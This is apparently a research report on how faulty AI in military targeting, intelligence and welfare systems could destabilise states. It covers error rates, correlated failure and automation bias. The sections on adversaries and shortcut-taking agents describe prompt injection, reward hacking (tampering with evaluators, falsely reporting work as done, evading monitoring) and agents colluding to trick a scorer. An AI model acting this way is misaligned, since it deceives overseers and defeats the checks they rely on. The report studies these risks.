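# How Malfunctioning AI in Military and Government Systems Could Destabilise States

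## The claim and the ideas it depends on

Armed forces and public agencies now use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out targets, write intelligence reports, look for fraud and help decide who receives a benefit. Most of the errors these systems make do little damage, because somebody notices them or because they affect nothing important. But some researchers claim that such errors, combined with competition between states and pressure inside institutions, could make a government lose the trust it needs to rule, or push two states towards a war that neither wants.

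*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (Clarke and Whittlestone, 2022) made an early version of the military half of the claim. It argued that automating military decisions could bring new and more catastrophic sources of error, especially if competition leads armed forces to automate too soon, and that conflict tends to erode trust and cooperation between countries. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) listed technical failures and operator errors alongside two less tangible dangers: changes in the setting in which leaders make decisions, and changes in how stable rival states think their relations are. The civilian half of the claim came mostly from scandals over automated welfare decisions.

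Put together, the claim is a chain of five steps, each of which depends on the one before.

1. An AI system in use produces a wrong output or takes a wrong action.
2. The organisation that runs the system does not catch the error before acting on it.
3. The error reaches people outside the organisation. They may be citizens who lose money or liberty, or another state whose ship or troops are on the receiving end.
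4. Those people respond. Citizens withdraw their trust, or the other state retaliates, puts its forces on alert or hurries its own systems into service.
5. The response changes how likely the next failure is.

The fifth step turns the chain into a loop, because the response to one failure can change the likelihood of another. The risk rises if a rival fields its own systems early, with less testing, and falls if an inquiry forces an agency to repair its procedures. The claim has a weaker form, in which a single failure could cause a serious crisis without the fifth step, and a stronger form, in which each failure makes others more likely.

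Real incidents often stop partway through these steps. In the spring of 2026, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because a chatbot had given a false account of its cargo, according to unnamed sources cited in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, so the incident stopped near the end of the second step.

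The first four steps can be written as a multiplication. The expected number of harmful responses in a year is the number of outputs the systems produce, multiplied by the share that are wrong, the share of wrong outputs that nobody catches, the share of those that reach outsiders, and the share of those that provoke a serious response. Each share may be small, but the number of outputs has grown very quickly.

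### Where armed forces and agencies use AI

Recent publicly available figures on military AI come mainly from the United States. Maas and colleagues name China, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and France as the other leading investors, and mention efforts in India, Israel and Japan.

The main AI system in US military operations is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. It began in 2017 as a project to label drone footage. It now draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Image-recognition software puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, and another component recommends a weapon for each target. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the US agency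 for satellite and map intelligence, said Maven could produce 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. With Maven, 20 people in one army corps reportedly do about as much targeting work as a cell of 2,000 did during the Iraq war.

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), a report from a defence conference. A Pentagon official said at the conference that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during the war with Iran, or roughly 340 a day. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. This consolidation matters for the arithmetic above because users who rely on the same system can all make the same mistake at once, a pattern known as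 correlated failure.

Palantir says the software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve every target, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Newsmax. On that description, Maven is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, summarises or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Intelligence reporting may be becoming more automated than targeting. Whitworth announced that from June 2026 Maven would send commanders some intelligence that was "100 percent machine-generated", with no person involved in preparing or distributing it, according to the longer text of the Tom's Hardware article on SoylentNews.

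Office work has changed even faster. Large language models, the basis of chatbots, are AI systems that learn from text and can then answer questions and write documents. The Pentagon opened a portal to commercial models, GenAI.mil, in December 2025. About 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, reported that by September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the portal, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported a higher official figure. The two counts conflict, but both are more than half the department. Staff entered tens of millions of prompts in the portal's first five months, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started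 a war'*. The portal offered Google's Gemini first, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, described the addition of ChatGPT and Grok. Officials plan to put such models on the secret and top-secret networks too.

In 2023, Maas and colleagues quoted the political scientist Michael Horowitz's view that most military uses of AI were in their infancy and would be away from the battlefield, in areas such as logistics and training. This still fairly describes much of GenAI.mil, which the Pentagon introduced for back-office work, but it no longer describes military AI as a whole. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the US military has used AI more in the Iran war than in any earlier conflict.

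The White House budget office compiles an inventory of AI uses in civilian government, which is the nearest thing to a full count. The 2025 inventory lists 3,611 uses across 56 agencies, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that about half of the listed uses, 1,818, were in service or on trial. Common types include summarising text, prediction and chatbots.

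According to the official figures, the total rose 105% in a year, from 1,757, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the rise at 69%, and its percentages imply a 2024 total of about 2,130. Clearer reporting rules probably account for some of the increase. The inventory is also a weak guide to how many decisions are at stake, because it counts a tool that ten people try out the same as one that sorts a million claims.

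Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning the output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's uses, just over half its list, support benefits processing and other services to the public. At the Department of Justice, 170 uses support law enforcement. Brookings found that agencies had not reported some of the required information on risk controls for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in service. This finding does not establish whether the agencies did the tests and failed to report them, or never did them.

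The extent of AI use in fraud detection is harder to estimate because the inventory leaves out any AI deployed by the Department of Government Efficiency. President Trump set up the department in 2025, and it had the task of using modern technology against "waste, fraud, and abuse".

### What counts as a malfunction

In the chain, a malfunction is when an AI system in use produces a wrong or unintended output or action, without anyone intending the harm. "In use" excludes errors that testers find in a laboratory. The definition is otherwise close to what other writers call an accident or a reliability failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, gives fabricated information, flawed code and misleading advice as examples. When a language model presents a false statement as fact, this is usually called a hallucination.

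*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) makes a finer distinction, between mistakes, in which a system causes harm without "realizing" it, and misalignment, in which it "knowingly" acts against its developer's intent. Both count as malfunctions in this report because no person wants the harm in either case.

Three other causes of harm can look the same from outside.

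Wrong input data is the problem people most often confuse with malfunction. If a database still lists a military building where a school now stands, software that converts the entry into accurate coordinates is working correctly, but the entry is false. Early accounts suggest that this kind of error led to the US strike on an Iranian school in 2026. Military Times reported that preliminary findings indicated US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence, and sources cited in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) blamed people. Better image recognition would not fix such an error, though a system that compared the entry with recent photographs might.

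Malicious misuse requires a person who means to do harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. An official who uses a surveillance tool to track political opponents is misusing it, and so is an enemy who feeds false signals to a sensor. Maas and colleagues list such adversarial attacks together with design flaws and unexpected behaviour, which makes sense for an engineer who has to guard against all of them. In the chain from malfunction to instability, attacks need to be separate from the other two, because a state that suspects an attack will respond differently from one that believes there was an accident.

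The last cause is a system that works as designed and does harm anyway. Suppose a welfare agency sets its fraud model to flag every doubtful claim because checking people costs it little, even though it knows most of those flagged will be innocent. The model works as specified, and the harm comes from the agency's choice of threshold and how it treats the people flagged. Similarly, military sensors that can find a rival's hidden missiles could make that rival nervous even if they never give a false reading.

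These distinctions are easier to define than to apply in an investigation. A chatbot may misread a document that was already out of date, and an agency may describe a bad policy as a technical fault because that is less embarrassing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible, notes that its categories overlap and that pressures in the wider system can amplify individual failures.

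### What counts as destabilisation

Destabilisation is a loss of a state's ability to govern or keep the peace, and it varies in severity. In the mildest form, a cabinet resigns and new ministers take over under the same constitution, while the courts and police carry on as before. One can even see this as a sign of health, since somebody has answered for the error.

A lasting loss of legitimacy is worse. Legitimacy is citizens' belief that a government has the right to rule and that they ought to obey it. When people lose that belief, they may evade taxes, ignore official advice or avoid agencies that exist to help them, and changing ministers does not restore it. Internal conflict, meaning organised violence within the country, and war with another state are more severe still.

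All of these fall below the threshold commonly used in writing on global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues, for instance, count only events that kill at least a million people, across several regions of the world, within a few years. A state can collapse with far fewer deaths. Evidence for one grade also doesn't carry over to the next, so we can infer little about the odds of a civil war from a benefits scandal that brings down a cabinet.

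Instability inside a state concerns a government and its own people. It tends to build over months or years from many separate decisions, and the government has ways to repair the damage, such as compensation, court rulings and elections. Instability between states can start with one event and develop within hours, and there is no higher authority to settle what happened. Two ideas from the study of war describe how it develops. Crisis instability exists when each side gains by striking first, so that a false alarm can start a war neither wants. Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side's deliberate act makes a conflict grow because the other side interprets it in a way the first did not foresee. Neither idea has much to do with a wrongly refused benefit, so the third and fourth steps of the chain need different evidence depending on whether the malfunction affects the state's own people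 or another state.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

Writers on AI policy long sorted risks into two groups, accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added a third, structural risks, which arise from incentives and surroundings and would remain much the same even if one person or one system behaved better. Later schemes include similar categories. The Google DeepMind paper uses "structural risks" for harms that no change to one person's conduct or one system's controls would have prevented, and *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) traces such risks to the rules and incentives that govern how people and organisations deal with each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which follow from wide deployment across society. According to *AI Safety is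 Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), the report's first edition counted market concentration and single points of failure among the systemic risks.

The five-step chain spans several categories in each of these schemes. Its first step is an accident by definition. The later steps are largely structural, because whether an organisation catches the error depends on staffing, deadlines and habits of review, and whether a rival government responds calmly depends on relations between the two countries. The chain also involves misuse if somebody exploits or fakes a failure. The Chinese ship incident would fall into two categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The chatbot's false account of the cargo is a malfunction. If officials accepted the resulting report too readily because it looked like ordinary intelligence, that resembles automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's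 output without enough checking, which the Safety Report places under systemic risks.

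## How AI systems go wrong in these settings

Most AI systems learn from examples, and developers usually estimate a system's error rate by testing it on other examples from the same collection. That estimate holds only while the cases in real use resemble the collection. They can stop resembling it when databases go out of date or enemies hide their vehicles, so a system with an excellent test score can still fail often in service.

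### Unfamiliar inputs and outdated records

Software that identifies military vehicles in images can score well on tests by learning the ground around the vehicles. For more than 25 years, the main test for radar images has been a public set covering ten types of military vehicle, and modern networks score about 99% on it. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the centre of each image, leaving only a thin frame of ground. A network trained on these frames still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, because the ground around each vehicle looked much the same in the training and test images.

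A network that relies on such clues does badly when the scene changes. On a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types, Shaya's network scored 96.8% on images from the places where it had trained and 22.8% on images from new places. Hiding the background raised the score in new places, but only to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. When Shaya left a few vehicle types without training images from the relevant angle, the network mostly labelled those vehicles as types it had better examples of. A test that uses the same places and angles as the training images would not reveal these failures.

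Camouflage has a similar effect on ordinary photographs. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its score for finding and correctly naming vehicles fell from 86.6 to 56.8 out of 100 when the vehicles had foliage, netting or other camouflage. Adding training pictures with computer-generated camouflage raised the score to 69.9, recovering a bit under half of the loss, but this worked only because the researchers knew what kind of change to prepare for.

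Accuracy figures for systems in service are scarce and older. Military Times cites Pentagon data from 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Maven has probably improved since. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes dramatic gains since exercises in 2023 and 2024 but gives no accuracy figure.

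Peacetime trials can even make a system less reliable in conditions they don't cover. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but tested only in temperate Europe. If engineers keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics, and nobody will find out until it is used there.

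Outdated records apparently led to the US strike on the Iranian school, and they can cause even software that works correctly to produce wrong outputs. Testers can miss this problem because they normally use records they have already checked. A model can also go out of date. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn of "drift", a decline in performance after deployment that operators may be unable to detect.

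### Hallucination

A language model answers a question by producing text that is likely to follow it, given the patterns in its training data. This process does not guarantee that the text is true, so a question about something that does not exist can get an answer as fluent as any other. In October 2025, West Midlands Police wrote a report on the risks of admitting Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters to a football match in Birmingham. The report cited an earlier match against West Ham United that never took place. In an official letter, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, Cooke (2026) reports that one interviewee from the force traced the error to a Microsoft Copilot search. The chief constable had said that the force used no AI to prepare the report.

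Measured hallucination rates depend heavily on what the testers ask. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked six fairly small models about things that do not exist. The models invented an answer 33.4% of the time when asked what the thing meant, but only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found rates from 22% to 94% across 26 leading models, according to *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026). *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models on programming tasks and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the software packages they named did not exist.

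*HalluWorld* (2026) may offer the most relevant result for intelligence work. The right answer to some of its questions was "cannot determine", and even the best models got about a quarter of these wrong. Intelligence analysts often face questions that the evidence cannot settle. An agency that tests a chatbot only on questions with known answers will learn little about how it handles such questions.

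Developers can reduce hallucination by training models to decline more often, but the models in *PhantomBench* that most reliably declined to describe imaginary things also tended to decline more questions about real ones.

### Confidence and rare events

Many systems attach a confidence score to each output. A system is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. According to Military Times, an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions in 2021, while its confidence score was 90%. The general who described the case called it "confidently wrong" and blamed unsuitable training data. Poor calibration can do more harm than low accuracy, because people often use the score to decide which outputs to check. A test that counts only right and wrong answers does not measure calibration, and good calibration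 on familiar cases may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

Language models have a milder version of the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested three models, since superseded, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions with known outcomes. Their probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, and all three overestimated how often the answer would be yes.

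A system whose error rates are known exactly can still mislead its users when it is used to detect something rare. Suppose an agency receives 1,000,000 claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and its software catches 90% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of honest claims.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Honest claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
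| All claims | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

The software sorts about 95% of claims correctly. But only 9,000 of the 58,500 claims it flags, or about 15%, are fraudulent, because honest claims far outnumber fraudulent ones. For half of the flagged claims to be fraudulent, the software would have to flag only about 0.9% of honest claims, down from 5%.

A test can easily hide this. Developers may test the software on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, since a random sample would contain very little fraud. With 100 claims of each kind, it would flag 90 fraudulent claims and 5 honest ones, so 95% of its flags would be correct. In service, only 15% would be correct, even with the same error rates. The same applies to sensors used to find rare weapons. If one vehicle in 1,000 is a missile launcher, more than 98% of the alarms from a detector with these error rates would be false.

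### Deception by an adversary

An adversary can deliberately cause similar errors by changing the system's input. For example, painted patterns can make a vehicle harder for software to detect. In tests reported in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025), one pattern cut an older detector's average score across several weather and lighting conditions from about 90 to 64 out of 100.

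Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page. A model that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. The security company Gray Swan measures this vulnerability in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. Given up to 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

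Tests with a fixed list of attacks can make a system look safer than it is, because real attackers change their methods when one fails. Zou (2025) argues this in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, citing a public contest in which testers eventually broke through every agent's defences. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks also worked on other models, so an enemy could practise on a model that anyone can download before attacking a government's system.

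### Agents that take shortcuts

An agent is an AI system that receives a goal and tools and carries out a series of steps by itself. Developers often train agents by rewarding them for passing a check. If an agent can pass without doing the work, training can teach it to do so, which researchers call reward hacking. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, built tasks with such shortcuts, including skipping verification steps and tampering with the functions that evaluate the result. An agent in an office might similarly check 50 of 500 records and report that it has checked them all.

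A better understanding of what users want does not necessarily stop AI models from cheating. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described models that cheated on tasks even though their answers to direct questions showed they could tell users would not want it.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. On Gray Swan's tracker, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios and two Anthropic models in 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica reports rates on the same tracker of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates were higher on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer,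 and 78% for Grok. The scenarios give agents an opportunity to cheat, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent would cheat on an average office task. But the differences suggest that the choice of model matters a great deal, including on a portal such as GenAI.mil that offers several.

Reward hacking is especially hard to catch before use because an agent can cheat on the test too. When NIST, the US standards agency, analysed agents' attempts at a set of cybersecurity exercises, it found that in a few cases an OpenAI model had found the solution online instead of working it out. A high score can therefore result from the fault that the test should expose. A researcher on CheatBench told IT Brew that plain instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help, but that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitoring.

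### Interaction between systems

Some failures appear only when one system's output becomes another's input. According to CSIS, language models connected to Maven can find patterns in thousands of detections from image-recognition software. If that software mistook lorries for missile launchers in an unfamiliar landscape, the language model could summarise the detections correctly and still report a build-up of launchers that does not exist. The summary might not mention that individual detections were doubtful.

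Small error rates add up when a system's components work in sequence, and testing each component separately would not reveal this. If each of five components is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five will be right only 77% of the time.

Agents can also influence each other in ways nobody planned. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, OpenAI agents under evaluation in the summer of 2026 used a message board to work on ways to trick the automated scorer, and that work led to an attack on another company.

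### Correlated failure

Organisations often check important work more than once to catch errors. If three independent checks each miss 5% of errors, about one error in 8,000 will get past all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). If the checks all use the same AI model, they may miss the same errors, and up to one in 20 could get through.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when many decision-makers rely on the same model. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) modelled this mathematically. According to the summary in *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a shared scoring rule can seem best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent evaluators would, because the decision-makers who share it make the same errors.

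Using different models helps less than one might hope, because they often make similar errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In Spiro's forecasting study, the errors of the three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77 (0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly correlated). Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

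Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, converted the correlation between agents' errors into an effective number of independent forecasters, N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation. Ten agents running on the same small model had a correlation of 0.70, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using 40 agents made almost no difference. Errors from different models had a correlation of 0.40, which would make ten agents equivalent to about 2.2. If two checks each missed 5% of errors and their misses had a correlation of 0.40, both would miss about one error in 47, compared with one in 400 if they were independent.

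In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question what these measurements mean, because two models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. When they allowed for difficulty, much of the apparent monoculture disappeared. They also found that this correction can hide real monoculture, because a flaw shared by nearly every model in a sample will make a question look hard. For one of their main datasets, they could not determine whether the questions were hard or the models shared a flaw.

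An agency that relies on a second check faces much the same immediate risk under either explanation, since both checks miss the error. The explanation does affect the remedy, because a different supplier will help if the fault belongs to one model, but not if the case is hard for all of them.

Monoculture may also do little harm in some settings. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) modelled a hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. A firm that wrongly rejects one applicant can usually hire another, which limits the total loss, but there is no similar limit on the harm from a false warning that passes every check.

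A senior Pentagon official said the department had been "single-threaded", or dependent on a single AI vendor, according to CSIS. It has since made agreements with several other vendors for its classified networks.

### Error rates and the number of errors

Newer models make fewer mistakes on many tests. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a factual quiz, scored from −100 to 100, that rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and ignores refusals. In November 2025 the best of 40 models scored 13 and only four scored above zero, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, a large improvement in about a year. The improvement does not extend to every kind of error. In the study of invented software packages, the best 2026 model did about as well as the best model from 2024. Armed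 forces may also get improvements late, because fitting a new model into classified systems takes a lot of work.

A fair comparison between AI systems and people has to include human mistakes. Human analysts in the Pentagon data were 84% accurate, so they were wrong about one time in six. Cooke's letter lists eight inaccurate statements in the West Midlands Police report and links only the invented match to AI. Another of the eight was that 5,000 Dutch police officers were deployed at a match in Amsterdam, when the Dutch police said they had deployed 1,200. A reliable model could well have produced a better report than the officers did.

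An AI system that errs less often than people will reduce the number of errors if it only takes over decisions they would have made anyway. But AI also makes it possible to take many more decisions, so the number of errors can rise even while the error rate falls. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of targets were wrong under the old methods and 5% are wrong with AI. Striking 100 targets a day under the old methods would produce 10 errors, while striking 1,000 a day with AI would produce 50. The error rate would have to fall to 1% to keep the number of errors at 10.

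The same calculation applies to office work on a larger scale. If each of the half a million people who use GenAI.mil nearly every day asked it one factual question a day, a 1% error rate would produce 5,000 false answers daily. Most would probably be harmless, but somebody would have to find the harmful ones.

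## Why human review and organisations miss errors

The usual safeguard against a wrong output is a person who has to approve it. How well this works depends on the reviewer's psychology and on the organisation, which decides what the reviewer sees, how long a review can take and who may stop the process. Sociologists were debating the role of organisations in accidents long before armed forces used AI to choose targets.

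### Normal accidents and high reliability

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that we should expect serious accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot see, and tightly coupled if these effects spread so fast that there is little time to stop an error. Small faults that would be harmless on their own can then combine and do damage before the staff understand what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, even when everyone in it is careful.

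Perrow's main example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. The operators then reduced the flow of cooling water, which was reasonable given what they thought was happening.

A benefits office can be complex too, but it is loosely coupled. A mistake in a file may sit for weeks before any money moves, which gives somebody time to correct it.

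In Perrow's theory, extra safeguards are only a partial remedy, because each adds parts that can fail or interact with the rest. Better management may not solve the problem either. A complex system needs people on the spot free to improvise when something unexpected happens, while a tightly coupled system needs everyone to follow central procedures quickly. Perrow doubted that an organisation could do both.

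Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, studied US aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power operations, which are dangerous and complex but have few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and attributed their record to leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and close study of small errors. On a carrier, rank decides most things in routine work, but in an emergency whoever knows most about the problem decides. Even a junior sailor can halt flight operations.

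Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), tested the two theories on US nuclear forces. They were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had money, discipline and every reason to avoid an accident, and no accidental nuclear war had happened. If the high-reliability theory was right, their records should have contained few close calls, but Sagan found many in formerly classified archives. In one case, an unstable pilot turned on both arming switches for the aircraft's nuclear bombs. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, false warnings led pilots and radar operators to believe that the United States was under nuclear attack. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) retells another of Sagan's cases from that crisis. Vandenberg Air Force Base in California had an Atlas missile ready for a test when the alert began and launched it on schedule, although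 Soviet observers could have mistaken it for an attack.

Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* gives three reasons why such organisations can't be made fully safe. Redundant safety devices often share a hidden weakness, so one fault defeats several of them. The parts of the system are tightly coupled, so a failure spreads quickly. And people protect their own careers and units, which limits what the organisation learns from its accidents.

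Defenders of high-reliability theory can point out that none of Sagan's close calls became a nuclear war. Sagan credits this more to the good sense of individuals than to the design of the system. Archival evidence can't fully settle the disagreement, because in every close call some safeguards failed and another worked. But high-reliability theory probably applies poorly to targeting, because an aircraft carrier's crew gets a great deal of practice and sees at once when a landing goes wrong, while someone at a desk who approves the wrong building as a target may never find out.

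### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias leads people to make errors of commission, when they follow wrong advice from a machine, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) measured how readily people follow a machine on a military task. They recruited about 1,000 adults from each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, though the Russian and Chinese samples covered only cities. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or wholly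 hidden.

After most of these judgements, a teammate offered an opinion and the participant could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the teammate was a human analyst or an AI algorithm, whether it had completed extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its opinion was right. Participants changed their answers 23% of the time.

How often participants followed the AI depended on how much they knew about AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into an index. They estimated that people at the bottom of the index changed their answers after AI advice 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people in the middle and 16% for people at the top. Their explanation is that people with no background distrust the technology, people with a little overestimate how well they understand it, and people with a lot know when to question it.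 Skill at the task also mattered. Participants who got every practice aircraft right changed their answers 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

These differences are fairly small. The main measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so it shows how much influence the AI had rather than how much harm it did.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could spot wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. These percentages are low partly because they include many trials in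 which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

Both groups made the opposite error far more often, rejecting correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials, although some participants may have been confident in their first answer. West Point's training might explain why the cadets did better when the AI was wrong, but the experiment can't establish this because the cadets also knew more about AI and took the test in 2025, whereas the public took it in 2022.

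*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments with serving personnel that came closer to real targeting. The researchers gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of an AI decision-support system used in targeting, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when many civilians were at risk, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky warns against reading too much into a single study.

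This result is hard to reconcile with early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searches for suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security, cites reports that operators in Gaza approved some of its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, the reviewers were following a policy, and a test of their psychology would not have detected the problem.

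Other experiments have had mixed results. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 81 Australian trainee officers watched videos of a person approaching a patrol and decided whether to shoot. AI labels on the screen, whether right or wrong, had no significant effect. The researchers blurred the videos for 27 of the trainees, in case the originals had been too clear for labels to matter, and still found none. But *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments on simulated kill decisions in which random advice from a robot made participants about 20% less accurate. Participants were more willing to change their answer from enemy to civilian ally than the reverse, so bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to shoot.

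Part of the explanation may be how much people could see for themselves. The Australian trainees could watch the person's hands, while a reviewer in a headquarters usually has a database entry and some images, and often can't tell from these alone whether a recommendation is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn's participants also had to commit to an answer before they received the AI's recommendation, which probably made them harder to sway than someone who starts from the recommendation and has no earlier answer to defend.

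The experiments also contained far more errors than a good system would produce. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. If 1% of targets are wrong and a reviewer clears 24 a day, the reviewer will see a wrong one about every four days, after nearly a hundred correct ones. Improving the software may therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

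There is less evidence about intelligence analysts. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in a CIA journal, warns that analysts may give AI-written assessments too much weight because the writing sounds authoritative. But in an experiment by Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence* (2025), 30 participants used 50 media articles to work on a series of intelligence tasks under time pressure. Those with an AI tool for searching and summarising produced better assessments than those without one, though they were no more confident in the sources.

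### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

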